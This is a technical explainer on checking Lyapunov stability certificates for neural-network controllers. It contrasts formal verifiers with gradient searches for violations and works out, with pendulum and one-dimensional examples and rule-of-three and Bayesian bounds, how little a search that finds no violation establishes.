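# Gradient search for Lyapunov violations in place of formal verification of learned controllers

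## What a Lyapunov certificate claims and how it can be checked

A controller is a rule that turns the measured state of a machine into commands for its motors. Engineers require at least that it be stable, meaning that the machine should settle at its intended resting point from any start within a known range. The classical way to prove stability is to find a Lyapunov function, named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, who published the theory in 1892. Such a function assigns a number to every state, much as energy does. If the number falls at every reachable state other than the resting point, the machine must end at the resting point.

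Researchers have recently trained neural networks to act as the controller, the Lyapunov function, or both. Training does not guarantee that the Lyapunov function's value falls everywhere, so a separate check is needed, and it must cover a continuum of states that cannot be tested one by one. Formal verification covers the whole continuum, but the computation it needs grows steeply with the number of state variables. For larger systems, some researchers instead use gradient search to look for a state where the value fails to fall, and report that they found none. The usefulness of such a report depends on what the Lyapunov function was meant to prove.

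### The decrease condition

Take a rigid rod with a weight at its end and a motor at its pivot, and let the task be to balance it upright. The rod's angle θ from the upright position and its angular velocity ω make up the state, written x. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, use this pendulum as a test case, with the equations

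dθ/dt = ω,  dω/dt = (g/l) sin θ − (β/ml²) ω + u/(ml²),

where m is the mass, l the length, g gravity, β friction and u the motor's torque. The gravity term has a plus sign because gravity pulls the rod away from upright. A controller makes u a function of the state. Put that function into the equations and they take the form dx/dt = f(x), with no free input left: this is the closed-loop system. An equilibrium is a state at which f is zero, so that the system stays put. The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the system converges to the equilibrium.

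A simple controller for the pendulum is u = −2mgl sin θ. It reverses the pull of gravity, so the closed loop becomes dω/dt = −(g/l) sin θ − (β/ml²) ω, the equation of an ordinary pendulum with friction, except that the upright position takes the place of the lowest point. The rod swings about upright and comes to rest there. However, a rod hanging straight down at rest stays there because it receives no torque (the sine of 180 degrees is zero), so the region of attraction excludes at least that state. The controller also requires a motor that can deliver a torque of 2mgl. Li and colleagues test one pendulum with a torque limit of 8.15mgl and another with 1.02mgl, which is barely enough to hold the rod horizontal.

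A Lyapunov function V is zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere. Its sublevel sets, the states at which V is below a threshold ρ, nest around the equilibrium like the contours of a bowl. Lyapunov's theorem concerns a bounded set S around the equilibrium that no trajectory leaves, which control theorists call an invariant set. In continuous time the decrease condition reads

∇V(x)·f(x) < 0 at every x in S other than the equilibrium.

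The left side is the rate at which V changes along the motion. If the condition holds, S lies inside the region of attraction. Many learned controllers act in discrete time steps, and for them Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, require

V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ) V(x) at every x in S,

with κ a fixed number between 0 and 1.

The discrete-time proof is by induction. Let S be the part of a box B where V is below ρ, and suppose that from every state in S the condition holds and the next state lies in B. After one step from any state in S, V is at most 1 − κ times its previous value, so it is still below ρ. The new state also lies in B, so it is in S, and the same argument applies to the next step. After t steps, V is therefore at most (1 − κ)ᵗ times its starting value. With κ = 0.1, at most about half a per cent of that value remains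 after fifty steps. V tends to zero, and since V is zero only at the equilibrium, the state tends to the equilibrium.

The proof applies the inequality at each state the trajectory reaches. Those states aren't known in advance, so the inequality must hold for every x in S. At a violation, a state where the inequality fails, the next value of V may exceed ρ, so the next state may lie outside S, where the theorem does not apply. A single violation therefore removes the guarantee for all of S, even for trajectories that would never have come near the violation.

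A network trained as V need not be exactly zero at the equilibrium, and small violations near it are then unavoidable. For continuous-time systems, *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires the decrease condition ∇V·f ≤ −κV only where c₁ ≤ V ≤ c₂, with c₁ small. Where the set V ≤ c₂ meets the edge of the box, the paper also requires that the motion not point outwards. Every trajectory that starts with V ≤ c₂ then enters the set V ≤ c₁ within time ln(c₂/c₁)/κ and stays there. This proves that trajectories get close to the equilibrium, but not that they converge to it.

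A controller can work well even when a candidate V fails the Lyapunov condition. For the pendulum, the most natural candidate is its energy under the reversed gravity, V = ½ω² + (g/l)(1 − cos θ). Its derivative along the motion is −(β/ml²) ω², which is negative while the rod moves and zero whenever ω is zero. The strict condition therefore fails at the turning point of every swing, and there are violations all along the line ω = 0. The rod still settles, as any pendulum with friction does, so the problem is the choice of V. Adding a small enough multiple of ω sin θ to the energy makes the condition hold at every state with θ strictly between −180 and 180 degrees, except upright at rest.

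Dai, Landry and colleagues (2021), in *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*, note that a system is stable exactly when some Lyapunov function exists for it. A violation therefore refutes the V being tested, but another V might still work. In their simulations, a pendulum converged from many starting points outside the region they had verified. For a quadrotor in three dimensions, V sometimes rose during a simulated flight because the physical model differed from the neural approximation used in the proof, yet the quadrotor still reached its hovering point. Such simulations cannot prove stability, but they show that a controller can still reach its target when its certificate fails.

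### Training against counterexamples

Finding a V that satisfies the condition everywhere is hard, and most work on learned certificates uses a loop called counterexample-guided training, or counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS). A learner adjusts the networks until the condition holds at a finite set of sample states. A second program then searches the whole region for a state where the condition fails. Any such state joins the samples, and the learner starts again.

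*Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks* (Abate, Ahmed and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example with the system dx/dt = −x + xy, dy/dt = −y on a disc of radius 100, and a V made of two hidden neurons that square their inputs. The first V satisfied the conditions at all the random samples but failed at a point that the checking program found. The second satisfied them at the samples and at that point but failed somewhere else. The checker proved that the third had no counterexample, which ended the loop of training and checking. The paper does not claim that the loop must end in general. A learner given one or two counterexamples at a time tends to fit those points alone and produce a series of near-identical failures, so Abate and colleagues add random points near each new counterexample before retraining.

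The loop does not specify the checking program, and the strength of the final result depends on that choice. If the checker can prove that no counterexample exists, the loop ends with a theorem, but a search that finds no counterexample does not prove that none exists.

### How a verifier reaches a proof

Abate and colleagues used a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula about numbers has a solution. To check that V decreases everywhere in the region except at the equilibrium, they gave the solver the negated claim, "x is in the region, x is not the equilibrium, and V fails to decrease at x". Any solution is a counterexample. If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", no such x exists and the original claim is proved.

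Chang, Roohi and Gao (2019), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, built their training loop on the solver dReal, which accepts sines and the smooth tanh functions inside their networks. Formulas with such functions cannot be decided exactly, so dReal works with a tolerance δ. Its "unsatisfiable" answers are reliable, but a "satisfiable" answer is guaranteed only for a slightly loosened version of the formula, so the state it returns may not be a real violation. This does not harm training, since a spurious counterexample is just one more sample. Chang and colleagues also excluded a small ball around the equilibrium from the formula, to avoid numerical trouble where all the quantities approach zero. For the pendulum, they obtained a V valid out to a radius of 6 in the space of angle and velocity. Abate and colleagues object that a proof that excludes such a ball establishes only a weaker, "practical"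 kind of stability. Their own method needs no such exclusion, but is restricted to polynomial networks.

Instead of the logical question, Dai and colleagues solved an optimization problem that finds the largest violation over all states in a box. They built every network from leaky ReLU units, which pass a positive input unchanged and scale a negative one down. Each unit switches between two straight lines, so one yes-or-no variable per unit describes it exactly, and the problem becomes linear once all these variables are set. A mixed-integer programming solver searches over the settings and discards groups of them when a bound shows that they cannot contain the maximum. If the largest violation is zero, reached at the equilibrium, the condition holds throughout the box. If it is positive, the solver returns the worst counterexample, along with others it found during the search. The machine's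 dynamics must also take the form of such a network, so the proof applies to an approximation of the machine. In the worst case, the work grows exponentially with the number of units.

The verifier α,β-CROWN uses bound propagation, which starts with an approximation and tightens it by subdivision. As Li and colleagues describe it in the 2026 tutorial, the verifier treats the whole condition (controller, dynamics and V together) as one function F, composed of elementary operations. To show that F is positive over a box of states, it encloses each curved operation between two straight lines, one below and one above, and carries these bounds through the composition to obtain a single linear function that lies below F. The minimum of a linear function over a box is at a corner and takes very little computation to find. If that minimum is positive, F is positive at every state in the box. If it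 is negative, the test is inconclusive, because the linear function may lie well below F. The verifier then cuts the box in two and repeats the calculation on each half, where straight lines fit more closely, a procedure called branch and bound.

For example, let F(x) = x² − sin x + 0.3 for x from 0 to 1.5. Its true minimum is about 0.07, so the claim "F is positive" is correct. We use the tangent at the midpoint of each interval as the lower line. Over the whole range, this gives a lower bound of −0.40, which is too low to prove the claim, so we split the range in half. The bound on the left half is +0.007, which proves the claim there. The bound on the right half is −0.02, so we split that half again and get bounds of 0.13 and 0.61. The proof is then complete, with three intervals.

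The number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of variables. Halving every side of a box makes 4 smaller boxes for the pendulum (two variables), 64 for a quadrotor that moves in a plane (six) and 4,096 for one that flies in three dimensions (twelve). Each further round of halving multiplies the count by the same factor. The verifier cuts only where it must and processes tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor, which makes larger problems manageable but doesn't stop the exponential growth. In continuous time the condition contains the product of ∇V and f, and Li and colleagues (2025) report that straight lines bound products poorly, so even more cutting is needed.

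Such a verifier proves the condition if its bounds establish it on every box, and refutes the condition if it finds a concrete state that violates it. If time or memory runs out with boxes still open, the condition remains undecided. The 2026 tutorial labels these results "verified", "falsified" and "unknown". Before computing any bounds, α,β-CROWN usually tries projected gradient descent (PGD), which moves a batch of trial states step by step towards larger violation and returns them to the box whenever they leave it. If PGD finds a violation, the run ends immediately. Finding none does not prove the condition, so the verifier goes on to compute bounds.

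### From solver to search

Chang and colleagues and Dai and colleagues called their solvers in every round of training, so finding each counterexample took as much computation as attempting a proof. Yang and colleagues instead searched for violations during training with PGD alone, which needs only gradients, and used α,β-CROWN for the proof after training had finished. A violation that PGD misses during training does little lasting harm, because the final proof cannot succeed while the violation remains. To find the largest sublevel set they can certify, they repeat the proof at a series of thresholds, so when they say the computationally heavy verification need run only once, they mean the whole verification stage.

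Yang and colleagues also changed what the verifier has to prove. α,β-CROWN accepts boxes, but a sublevel set has a curved boundary. Earlier authors proved the decrease over the whole box and then took the largest sublevel set that fits inside, because a verified box need not itself be a region of attraction: V can fall while the state leaves the box. Yang and colleagues instead require that each state in the box either have V at or above ρ, or satisfy the decrease condition and remain in the box at the next step. Their example is a plant that shrinks its two-dimensional state by a tenth at each step, with V the squared distance from the origin. On the square from −1 to 1, the earlier method certifies only the inscribed disc, while theirs certifies the whole square. For a planar quadrotor, training succeeded only with the new condition. When the decrease was required over the entire box, PGD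 kept finding counterexamples, many of them presumably at states where convergence didn't need to be guaranteed.

That scheme uses the search to support a proof, whereas Li and colleagues (2025) use the search alone where a proof is infeasible. They name three checks of decreasing strength. Formal verification establishes the band condition at every state, by bound propagation and branch and bound. What they call empirical PGD verification uses a strong PGD attack to search for violations of the same condition, and "succeeds" if it finds none. Monte Carlo trajectory verification draws random starting states from the outer sublevel set, simulates the closed loop from each, and records whether the trajectories reach the equilibrium. They apply the checks in reverse order, starting with simulation, and note that a formal proof implies success in the other two.

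The word "verification" refers to several different kinds of checks. A PGD search can refute the decrease condition but cannot prove it. Here, finding no violation counts as success, whereas in α,β-CROWN it is conventionally the point at which the attempt at a formal proof begins. Simulation tests whether sampled trajectories converge, which is the theorem's conclusion, and does not check the decrease condition, which is its premise. For example, with the energy function of the balanced pendulum, every simulated trajectory that starts in a sublevel set excluding the hanging position converges, even though the decrease condition fails at every turning point in that set.

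## How projected gradient descent searches for a violation

Looking for a violation is an optimization problem. Take a function L of the state, the objective, that is positive where the decrease condition fails, and look for its largest value in the region. In continuous time the plainest choice is the rate of change of V itself, L(x) = ∇V(x)·f(x). Dai and colleagues solved a problem of this kind exactly, with a mixed-integer solver. PGD instead starts from many random states, moves each of them uphill on L in short steps, and stops after a fixed number of steps, whether or not any state has reached the top. (The name says "descent" because the method usually minimizes something. Here it climbs.)

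### The procedure and its settings

For a box-shaped region B, one search runs as follows.

1. Draw N starting states at random from B and evaluate L at each.
2. Compute the gradient ∇L at each state, which is the direction in which L rises fastest.
3. Move each state in that direction: x becomes x + β∇L(x), where β is the step size.
4. Project each state back onto B: if a coordinate has passed its limit, set it to the limit.
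5. Evaluate L at the new states, and keep the state with the largest value so far.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 K times. If the largest value is positive, the kept state is a violation. Otherwise the search is clean.

Computing the gradient by backpropagation takes a small multiple of the work of computing L, whether the state has two variables or twelve. Projecting onto a box takes almost no work, which is a good reason to search within a box and use the objective to account for the curved boundary of the sublevel set.

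Published versions differ from this outline in small ways. The algorithm printed in Li and colleagues' 2025 paper has no projection, so a state can leave the region. Yang and colleagues' version adds the final states to the training set and does not keep the worst state found along the way. Some programs use only the sign of each gradient component, so every coordinate moves by the same fixed amount.

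Anyone can confirm a violation by evaluating the decrease condition at the reported state. A search that finds no violation provides no such state to check, so its value as evidence depends on how thorough it was. A report of such a search should therefore include the number of starting states, the number of steps, the step size, the objective, the region searched (noting any part left out), and the tolerance, which is the amount by which a state must break the condition to count as a violation.

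Papers often omit some of the search settings. Yang and colleagues list the step sizes as inputs to their algorithm but give no values, and Li and colleagues call the attack in their final check "strong" without describing it. Searches during training are better documented. The README of *Two Stage Neural Controller Training*, the code released with Li and colleagues' paper, gives an example command for the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard two-variable test system. The command sets 60,000 points, 300 steps and a step size of 0.1, which comes to 18 million gradient evaluations per search.

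In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) train mainly on guaranteed bounds and use PGD as a supplement. They split the region into sub-boxes and search each one with 10 PGD steps, using a step size of a quarter of the sub-box's width. For the pendulum, they begin with 58,080 sub-boxes in a region 24 units wide in each variable, so each sub-box is about 0.1 wide and each step about 0.025. They note that PGD may not find the true maximum.

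The region can itself depend on a search. Yang and colleagues sample states on the surface of the box, use PGD to minimize V along that surface, and set the threshold ρ of the sublevel set to a multiple of the lowest value found. In the instructions for their released code, *Lyapunov Stable NN Controllers*, they tell users to lower the multiplier if PGD still finds counterexamples after training, until it finds none. The procedure is sound because formal verification follows. Without verification, tuning the multiplier would guarantee that the final search found no counterexamples, and a weaker search would produce a larger claimed region.

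### A narrow violation on a line

A one-dimensional system shows how the settings interact. Let V = x², let the region be the interval from −1 to 1, and let the state follow

dx/dt = −x + 0.9·exp(−((x − 0.8)/0.01)²).

The first term alone would bring every state to zero. The second is a bump of height 0.9 at x = 0.8, negligible more than a few hundredths away. The objective is

L(x) = 2x·(dx/dt) = −2x² + 1.8x·exp(−((x − 0.8)/0.01)²).

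Close to 0.8 the bump outweighs the first term, and V rises. L is positive between 0.7965 and 0.8034, with a peak of 0.16 very near 0.8. The violating interval is 0.0069 wide, or 0.34 per cent of the region.

In this example the system itself fails to settle at zero from some states, unlike the balanced pendulum, where the energy function violated the condition but the rod still settled. At 0.8034 the two terms cancel, so a state there does not move. States that start higher fall to this point and stop, and states inside the violating interval rise to it. No trajectory that starts above 0.7965 reaches zero. Such starting states make up 10 per cent of the region, so simulating from a random state reveals the failure one time in ten, whereas evaluating the decrease condition at a random state reveals it about one time in 290.

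Gradient ascent does about as well as simulation. Away from the bump, the gradient of L is −4x, which points towards zero. A search that starts at 1 therefore moves towards zero until it reaches the bump, then climbs it. With enough sufficiently small steps, every search that starts above 0.777 ends at the peak. This basin covers 11 per cent of the region and is about thirty times as wide as the violation. Searches from the other 89 per cent converge to zero, so a dependable search needs a few dozen restarts.

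Most of that basin exists because the violation lies on the way to zero, and a state on a line cannot go around it. If the same bump is placed at a single point of a two-dimensional system whose state otherwise heads straight for the origin, most ascents pass it at a distance. Only starts close to the bump or in a narrow wedge behind it reach the violation, and these make up less than 1% of a disc of radius 1.

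### Step size and number of steps

The 11 per cent figure is for steps small enough to settle on the peak. Near the peak, L is almost a parabola. At a distance d from the top, the gradient is about −28,800·d, so one step changes the distance to (1 − 28,800β)·d. The distance shrinks only if β is below 2/28,800, or about 7 × 10⁻⁵. On the long slope between 1 and the bump, a step of that size multiplies x by 0.9997, so a start at x = 1 needs roughly 700 steps to reach the violation.

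If the program stops after 300 steps, only starting points below about x = 0.89 arrive in time, and the basin shrinks from 11 to 6 per cent. If it stops after 10 steps, the basin is about 2 per cent. A bump's curvature grows with the inverse square of its width, so a bump a tenth as wide would need steps a hundred times smaller, and a search starting at x = 1 would take about 80,000 steps.

Larger steps need fewer iterations but can jump over the peak. With β = 0.001, a search starting at x = 1 reaches 0.804 after 50 steps, just above the violating interval. The gradient there is about −106, so the next step lands near 0.70, and later steps take the state to zero. A search can also start at a violation and leave it. From 0.803, where V rises, the first step of this size leads to 0.72. A program that checks only the final states misses the violation at 0.803, while one that keeps the worst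 state visited still reports it.

Using only the sign of the gradient and taking steps of fixed length avoids both slow progress and sudden leaps. With steps of 0.005, a search starting at x = 1 reaches 0.8 in 40 steps and cannot jump over an interval 0.0069 wide. With steps of 0.02, a search starting at 0.99 moves down to 0.81 and then alternates between 0.79 and 0.81 indefinitely, missing the violation between them. The step length has to be smaller than the width of the violation, which nobody knows before finding it.

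The value of β also means little without the scale of V. Multiplying V by 10 doesn't change what can be proved with it, but makes its gradients ten times as long, so the same β produces steps ten times as long. Shi and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by giving the step size relative to the box.

### Objectives that go flat

PGD can move a state only where L has a slope, and some published objectives have none over most of the region. The two for discrete time use the same quantities. One is F(x) = V(next state) − (1 − κ)V(x), which is positive where V does not fall fast enough. The other, H(x), is the total distance by which the next state overshoots the limits of the box, and is zero if it stays inside. With c₀ a fixed positive weight, Yang and colleagues print the objective

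L = max(0, min(max(0, F) + c₀H, ρ − V)).

Shi and colleagues print almost the same formula without the outer maximum:

L = min(max(0, F) + H, ρ − V).

For continuous time, Li and colleagues use

L = min(∇V·f, V − c′, c − V),

where c′ and c are the lower and upper thresholds of the band in which V must decrease. In all three, the minimum acts as a logical "and": L is positive only if the state lies in the region that matters (a sublevel set or a band) and also breaks the condition. All three therefore classify a violating state correctly. They differ in what happens to a state that does not violate.

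| State | Yang and colleagues | Shi and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the sublevel set or band, violating | positive, sloped | positive, sloped | positive, sloped |
| In the sublevel set or band, not violating | zero, flat | zero, flat | negative, sloped |
| Outside it | zero, flat | negative, sloped towards it | negative, sloped |

With the first formula, a starting point that does not already violate the condition has a zero gradient and never moves. The search therefore finds a violation only if a randomly drawn starting point already is one, however many steps it takes. The steps can only turn a small violation into a larger one. In the one-dimensional example, replacing L with max(0, L) shrinks the basin from 11 per cent to 0.34 per cent, so that it covers only the violating interval.

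This matters little early in training, when violations are common, many starting points already land on one, and larger violations presumably make better training samples. It matters more at the end, when the remaining violations are small. Yang and colleagues report that for a quadrotor with a lidar sensor, training quickly reached a stage where PGD could not find any counterexamples. If their program maximized the printed formula, this means only that no randomly drawn state violated the condition, which is much weaker evidence than a failed gradient search. Their conclusions do not depend on PGD, since they checked the result with α,β-CROWN.

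The second formula is equally flat inside the sublevel set, but a point that starts outside moves towards lower V until it crosses the edge, where it stops unless it has landed on a violation. The search therefore tests the edge of the sublevel set more densely than the interior. This is sensible because Li and colleagues find that small counterexamples tend to survive training near the thresholds. In the one-dimensional example with ρ = 0.7, the sublevel set ends at 0.837. Points that start above that value move down to it and stop before reaching the violation at 0.8. Shi and colleagues confine each search to a sub-box, so a point can reach the edge only if the edge crosses its sub-box.

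Only the third formula has a nonzero gradient at non-violating states inside the band, because it equals ∇V·f there. Gradient ascent can therefore move such a state towards a violation. The theorem of Li and colleagues also requires that no state leave the box through its edge. The formula has no term for this condition, so it needs a separate search along the edge.

*Neural-NPV Control* (Niloy, Hallmark and colleagues, 2026) also uses objectives that keep a slope. It treats systems that depend on a measured, time-varying quantity, such as the wind force on a quadrotor. The first objective, dV/dt + k₃‖x‖² with k₃ a positive constant, is positive where V falls more slowly than required. The second takes the minimum of this and the distance below the threshold, as Li and colleagues do. PGD moves the state and the varying quantity together. The rate at which that quantity changes enters dV/dt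 linearly, so the worst rate is always one of the extremes, and the program tries them all (eight for the quadrotor).

These properties hold for the printed formulas, but the code may compute something else. Shi and colleagues mention that the network architectures in Yang and colleagues' source code differ slightly from those in the paper. Shi and colleagues also train with a small margin ε, meant to push L below −ε. Their printed L is never negative inside the sublevel set, so either the margin has no effect there or their code uses a different expression. A report that a search found no violations should therefore be judged by the objective in the code.

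### Why starts end at the equilibrium

An objective with a slope has the drawback that ascents tend to end at the equilibrium when the decrease condition holds strictly everywhere else. At the equilibrium the state stays where it is and V is zero, so F and ∇V·f are both zero. L is negative everywhere else, which makes the equilibrium the highest point of the whole region. For the shrinking plant of Yang and colleagues, with V = ‖x‖² and κ = 0.1, F is −0.09‖x‖². With β = 1, each step of PGD brings the state 18 per cent closer to the origin, so every start ends there with a final value of zero.

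Such an ascent tests L along its path but contributes nothing after it reaches the equilibrium. The value of F there is also unreliable, because it is the difference between two tiny numbers and rounding errors can give it either sign. If the learned V is not exactly zero at the equilibrium, PGD would also keep returning the small violations around it instead of more serious ones elsewhere.

Researchers therefore exclude a small set around the equilibrium from the search. According to Li and colleagues, Yang and colleagues exclude a rectangle. Li and colleagues instead exclude the set where V is below c′, which trajectories cannot leave, and choose c′ just above the value of V at the equilibrium. In their two-variable examples, the excluded set occupies at most 0.08 per cent of the estimated region of attraction. For the six-variable systems, none of 50 million random samples fell inside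 it.

The term V − c′ in their objective stops ascents before they reach the equilibrium, but only after they have left the band. In the one-dimensional example with c′ = 0.01, the band begins at |x| = 0.1, and the ascents stop at about |x| = 0.058, where −2x² and x² − 0.01 are equal. A program could replace these states with new random samples, since they will not move again.

Searching in small boxes also limits the drift, because the projection keeps each state in its own box. Li and colleagues do this inside their verifier. When the bounds fail on some sub-boxes, the program picks the one with the worst bound, searches it for a counterexample, and moves c′ or c just past any it finds. They say this is much easier than searching the whole region and can reveal counterexamples that training missed. It is also easier in the one-dimensional example, where the basin covers 73 per cent of the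 starts in a box from 0.75 to 0.85, instead of 11 per cent.

A mistake in the excluded set can remove far more than a neighbourhood of the equilibrium from the search. Yang and colleagues found such a mistake in the verification code that Wu and colleagues released with a 2023 paper. The code was for an aircraft model whose states lie in a box, with six variables each between −1 and 1. Wu and colleagues intended to skip states whose largest coordinate is below 0.1 in size, which make up a millionth of the box. The code tested the smallest coordinate instead, so it skipped every state with any coordinate below 0.1 in size, or 47 per cent of the box. With the correct region, training no longer succeeded.

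A tolerance can replace an excluded set around the equilibrium, since violations there are usually small. Niloy and colleagues use a tolerance of 10⁻³ and pass a controller if about 1 per cent or less of the states produced by PGD violate the condition. Their pendulum and quadrotor controllers both passed, with about 1 per cent of a million states in violation, or some ten thousand counterexamples to their decrease condition. V may still decrease at many of these states, but more slowly than required.

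Unlike an excluded set, a tolerance applies everywhere, and its effect depends on the scale of V. The violation in the one-dimensional example peaks at 0.16, far above a tolerance of 10⁻³. Dividing V by 200 lowers the peak to 0.0008. A search with that tolerance would then report no violation from any starting state, even though a tenth of the trajectories would still stall at 0.8034.

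## What a failed search establishes in logic and probability

A single violation refutes the decrease condition, however the program found it. A careful user will recheck it in higher precision, because rounding can change the sign of a small value. If the violation remains, V fails the condition on every sublevel set that contains that state. The condition may still hold on a sublevel set whose threshold is below the value of V at that state.

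A search that finds no violation proves nothing about the states it did not visit. Havens, Keivan and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting PGD Attacks for Stability Analysis of Large-Scale Nonlinear Systems*, describe the same limit for a search that uses no Lyapunov function. They run PGD to look for a starting state, within a ball around the equilibrium, from which the system is still too far from the equilibrium after a fixed number of time steps. Any such state, even if it is not the worst, shows that the ball is too large. Showing that the ball is small enough requires the global maximum of the final distance, and they acknowledge that no strong theory guarantees that PGD finds it. In practice they run PGD from several random states, treat the worst result as the maximum, and look for the largest ball that passes. Missing a bad state can therefore only make the estimated region larger.

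More computation does not remove the asymmetry. The example command for the Van der Pol oscillator evaluates the objective L and its gradient at 18 million states, but some small ball between those states contains none of them. Suppose someone changes the dynamics only inside that ball, by enough to make V rise there. The program computes the same values and gradients as before, so the search takes the same path and again finds no violation, although one now exists. Ruling out the changed system requires a limit on how sharply L can change between neighbouring states, such as a Lipschitz constant. For a given network, the weights determine whether a violation exists, but PGD uses them only to compute values and gradients at individual states.

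### Random restarts as independent trials

A clean search does support a statistical conclusion if its starting states are random. Boender and Rinnooy Kan (1985), in *Bayesian Stopping Rules for Multistart Global Optimization Methods*, start from a simple observation. If a program runs the same local search from independent random points, each run has a fixed probability of ending at a given optimum, equal to the share of starting points that lead there. For violations, let p be the share of the starting distribution that the basin covers. One restart misses with probability 1 − p, and N independent restarts all miss with probability

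(1 − p)ᴺ.

With p = 0.01 and N = 300, this is 4.9 per cent.

After a clean search, N is known and p is not. The largest p that remains reasonably compatible with the result is the one for which a clean search would still happen one time in twenty. Setting (1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives N ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/N.

This is the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on p. For 99 per cent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. If none of the Van der Pol command's 60,000 restarts found a violation, the 95 per cent bound would be 0.005 per cent.

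Medical statisticians use the same formula, which they call the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who report operations without complications. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging that caused no serious reaction in its first 167 patients. The rule gives an upper bound of 3/167, or 1.8 per cent, on the rate of such reactions. The older agent caused them in 0.15 per cent of patients, so these data do not rule out that the new agent causes them twelve times as often.

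For PGD, N is the number of restarts. The 300 steps of one run depend on each other and count as one trial, so the 18 million gradient evaluations in the example amount to 60,000 trials. Repeating a search with the same random seed adds no trials. p is the basin's probability under the starting distribution the program used, which need not be uniform.

The bound also applies only to the procedure that produced it. A search that finds no violation gives the same 3/N bound whether its step size and objective are good or poor. With a poor choice of either, however, the basin being bounded may be hardly larger than the violation itself.

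The bound also does not establish whether a violation exists. Li and colleagues exclude a set around the equilibrium of their six-variable systems, and 50 million random samples all missed it. By the rule of three, the set makes up less than 6 in 100 million of the sampled region. That conclusion is sound, yet the set exists, since it contains the equilibrium. The same samples would have missed a violation of the same size.

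A small violation can also have large effects. In the one-dimensional example, a bump just as high but a thousand times narrower would still stop the 10 per cent of trajectories that start beyond it. If the program keeps the worst state it visits, including the first, then every violating state belongs to the basin, and 3/N also bounds the share of violating states, but not the share of starting states from which the machine fails.

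### Restarts and computation in the one-dimensional example

With that example's basin of 11 per cent, PGD needs about 26 restarts (ln 0.05 / ln 0.89) for a 95 per cent chance of detecting the violation. Checking the decrease condition at random states takes about 870 samples for the same chance. Stopping each PGD run after 300 steps raises the number of restarts needed to 49, and stopping after 10 steps raises it to about 150.

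Counting only restarts understates the computation that gradient search needs. At 700 small steps per run, 26 runs use about 18,000 gradient evaluations, while random sampling uses 870 evaluations of L. Steps of fixed length 0.005 reduce the number of steps per run to 40 and the total to about 1,000, which is no better than random sampling. In general, runs of K steps reduce computation only if the basin is more than about K times as large as the violation, and here it is about thirty times as large.

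Gradient search has its clearest advantage over random sampling in systems with many variables. If a basin is ten times as wide as the violation in every direction, it is 100 times as large in two dimensions and a million times as large in six. In six dimensions, this gain far outweighs the few hundred steps that each run takes. However, the number of restarts that gradient search needs can also grow enormously with the number of variables.

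### How dimension changes the number of restarts

Suppose that the region is a ball and the basin is a smaller ball with 0.3 times its radius. In d dimensions, the basin fills 0.3ᵈ of the region's volume. The table gives the number of restarts needed to find the basin with 95 per cent probability. The last column gives the largest basin radius, as a fraction of the region's, that 60,000 restarts without a violation cannot rule out with 95 per cent confidence.

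| State variables | Basin's share | Restarts for 95% detection | Radius left open by 60,000 clean restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | 32 | 0.007 |
| 6 | 0.073% | 4,100 | 0.19 |
| 12 | 0.000053% | 5.6 million | 0.44 |

The same number of clean restarts can provide very different evidence about the width of the basins that remain, depending on the dimension. In two dimensions, 60,000 clean restarts exclude all but very narrow basins, while in twelve they are compatible with a basin almost half as wide as the region.

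Real basins need not shrink like this, because a violation may depend on only one or two of the variables. If V fails to fall wherever a tilt angle exceeds nine-tenths of its limit, the violating states fill a tenth of the box, whether it has two variables or twelve. Gradient ascent can also reach a violation from distant starting points, as it does on the line. Nobody knows the shape of a learned network's basins in advance, so the table shows how bad the problem can become but does not predict how many restarts a particular controller needs.

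The location of a violation also matters, because the small counterexamples that survive Li and colleagues' training method tend to lie near the band's two thresholds. If the band is roughly ball-shaped, the outermost 5 per cent of its radius contains 10 per cent of the area in two dimensions and 46 per cent of the volume in twelve. Random starts in a high-dimensional band therefore often lie close to the outer threshold. Almost none lie near the inner one, so a search can find violations there only if its ascents lead inwards.

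Many starts may fall outside the band. For the cartpole, a cart that balances a pole and has four state variables, Li and colleagues found that the final region of attraction fills less than 1 per cent of the training box. Of 60,000 uniform starts in that box, fewer than about 600 would land in the region. If the objective does not move the others into the region, the search has at most about 600 useful trials, and the bound on the basin's share of the region of attraction is 0.5 per cent instead of 0.005 per cent.

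### The probability that a violation exists

A user of the controller wants to know whether V has a violation, and a bound on p does not answer that. In *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, Bertolino and Strigini (1998) distinguish the claim that a program rarely fails from the claim that it contains no fault. They consider an aircraft type that makes 3.6 million flights over its lifetime. If its software fails on one flight in ten million, the chance of at least one failure during those flights is 30 per cent. If instead there is a 90 per cent probability that the software has no fault, the chance of failure is at most 10 per cent for any number of flights.

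The 3/N bound is a claim of the first kind, about how rarely something happens. Lyapunov's theorem requires the second kind, that no violation exists. Bertolino and Strigini also object that a confidence level takes no account of how common faulty programs were before testing. Bayes' theorem includes this information. Let π be the probability, before the search, that V has a violation, and suppose that its basin would have share p. After N clean restarts, the probability of a violation is

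π(1 − p)ᴺ / [π(1 − p)ᴺ + 1 − π].

Let π be the prior probability that a violation exists, and p the chance that a single restart finds it if it does. With π = 0.5 and p = 0.01, a clean search of N = 300 independent restarts lowers the probability of a violation from 50 to about 5 per cent. If p = 0.00001, the search will almost certainly come back clean whether or not a violation exists, so the probability stays at about 50 per cent. Even 60,000 clean restarts lower it only to 35 per cent. The result also depends on the prior. With π = 0.9 and p = 0.01, 300 clean restarts leave a 31 per cent probability of a violation.

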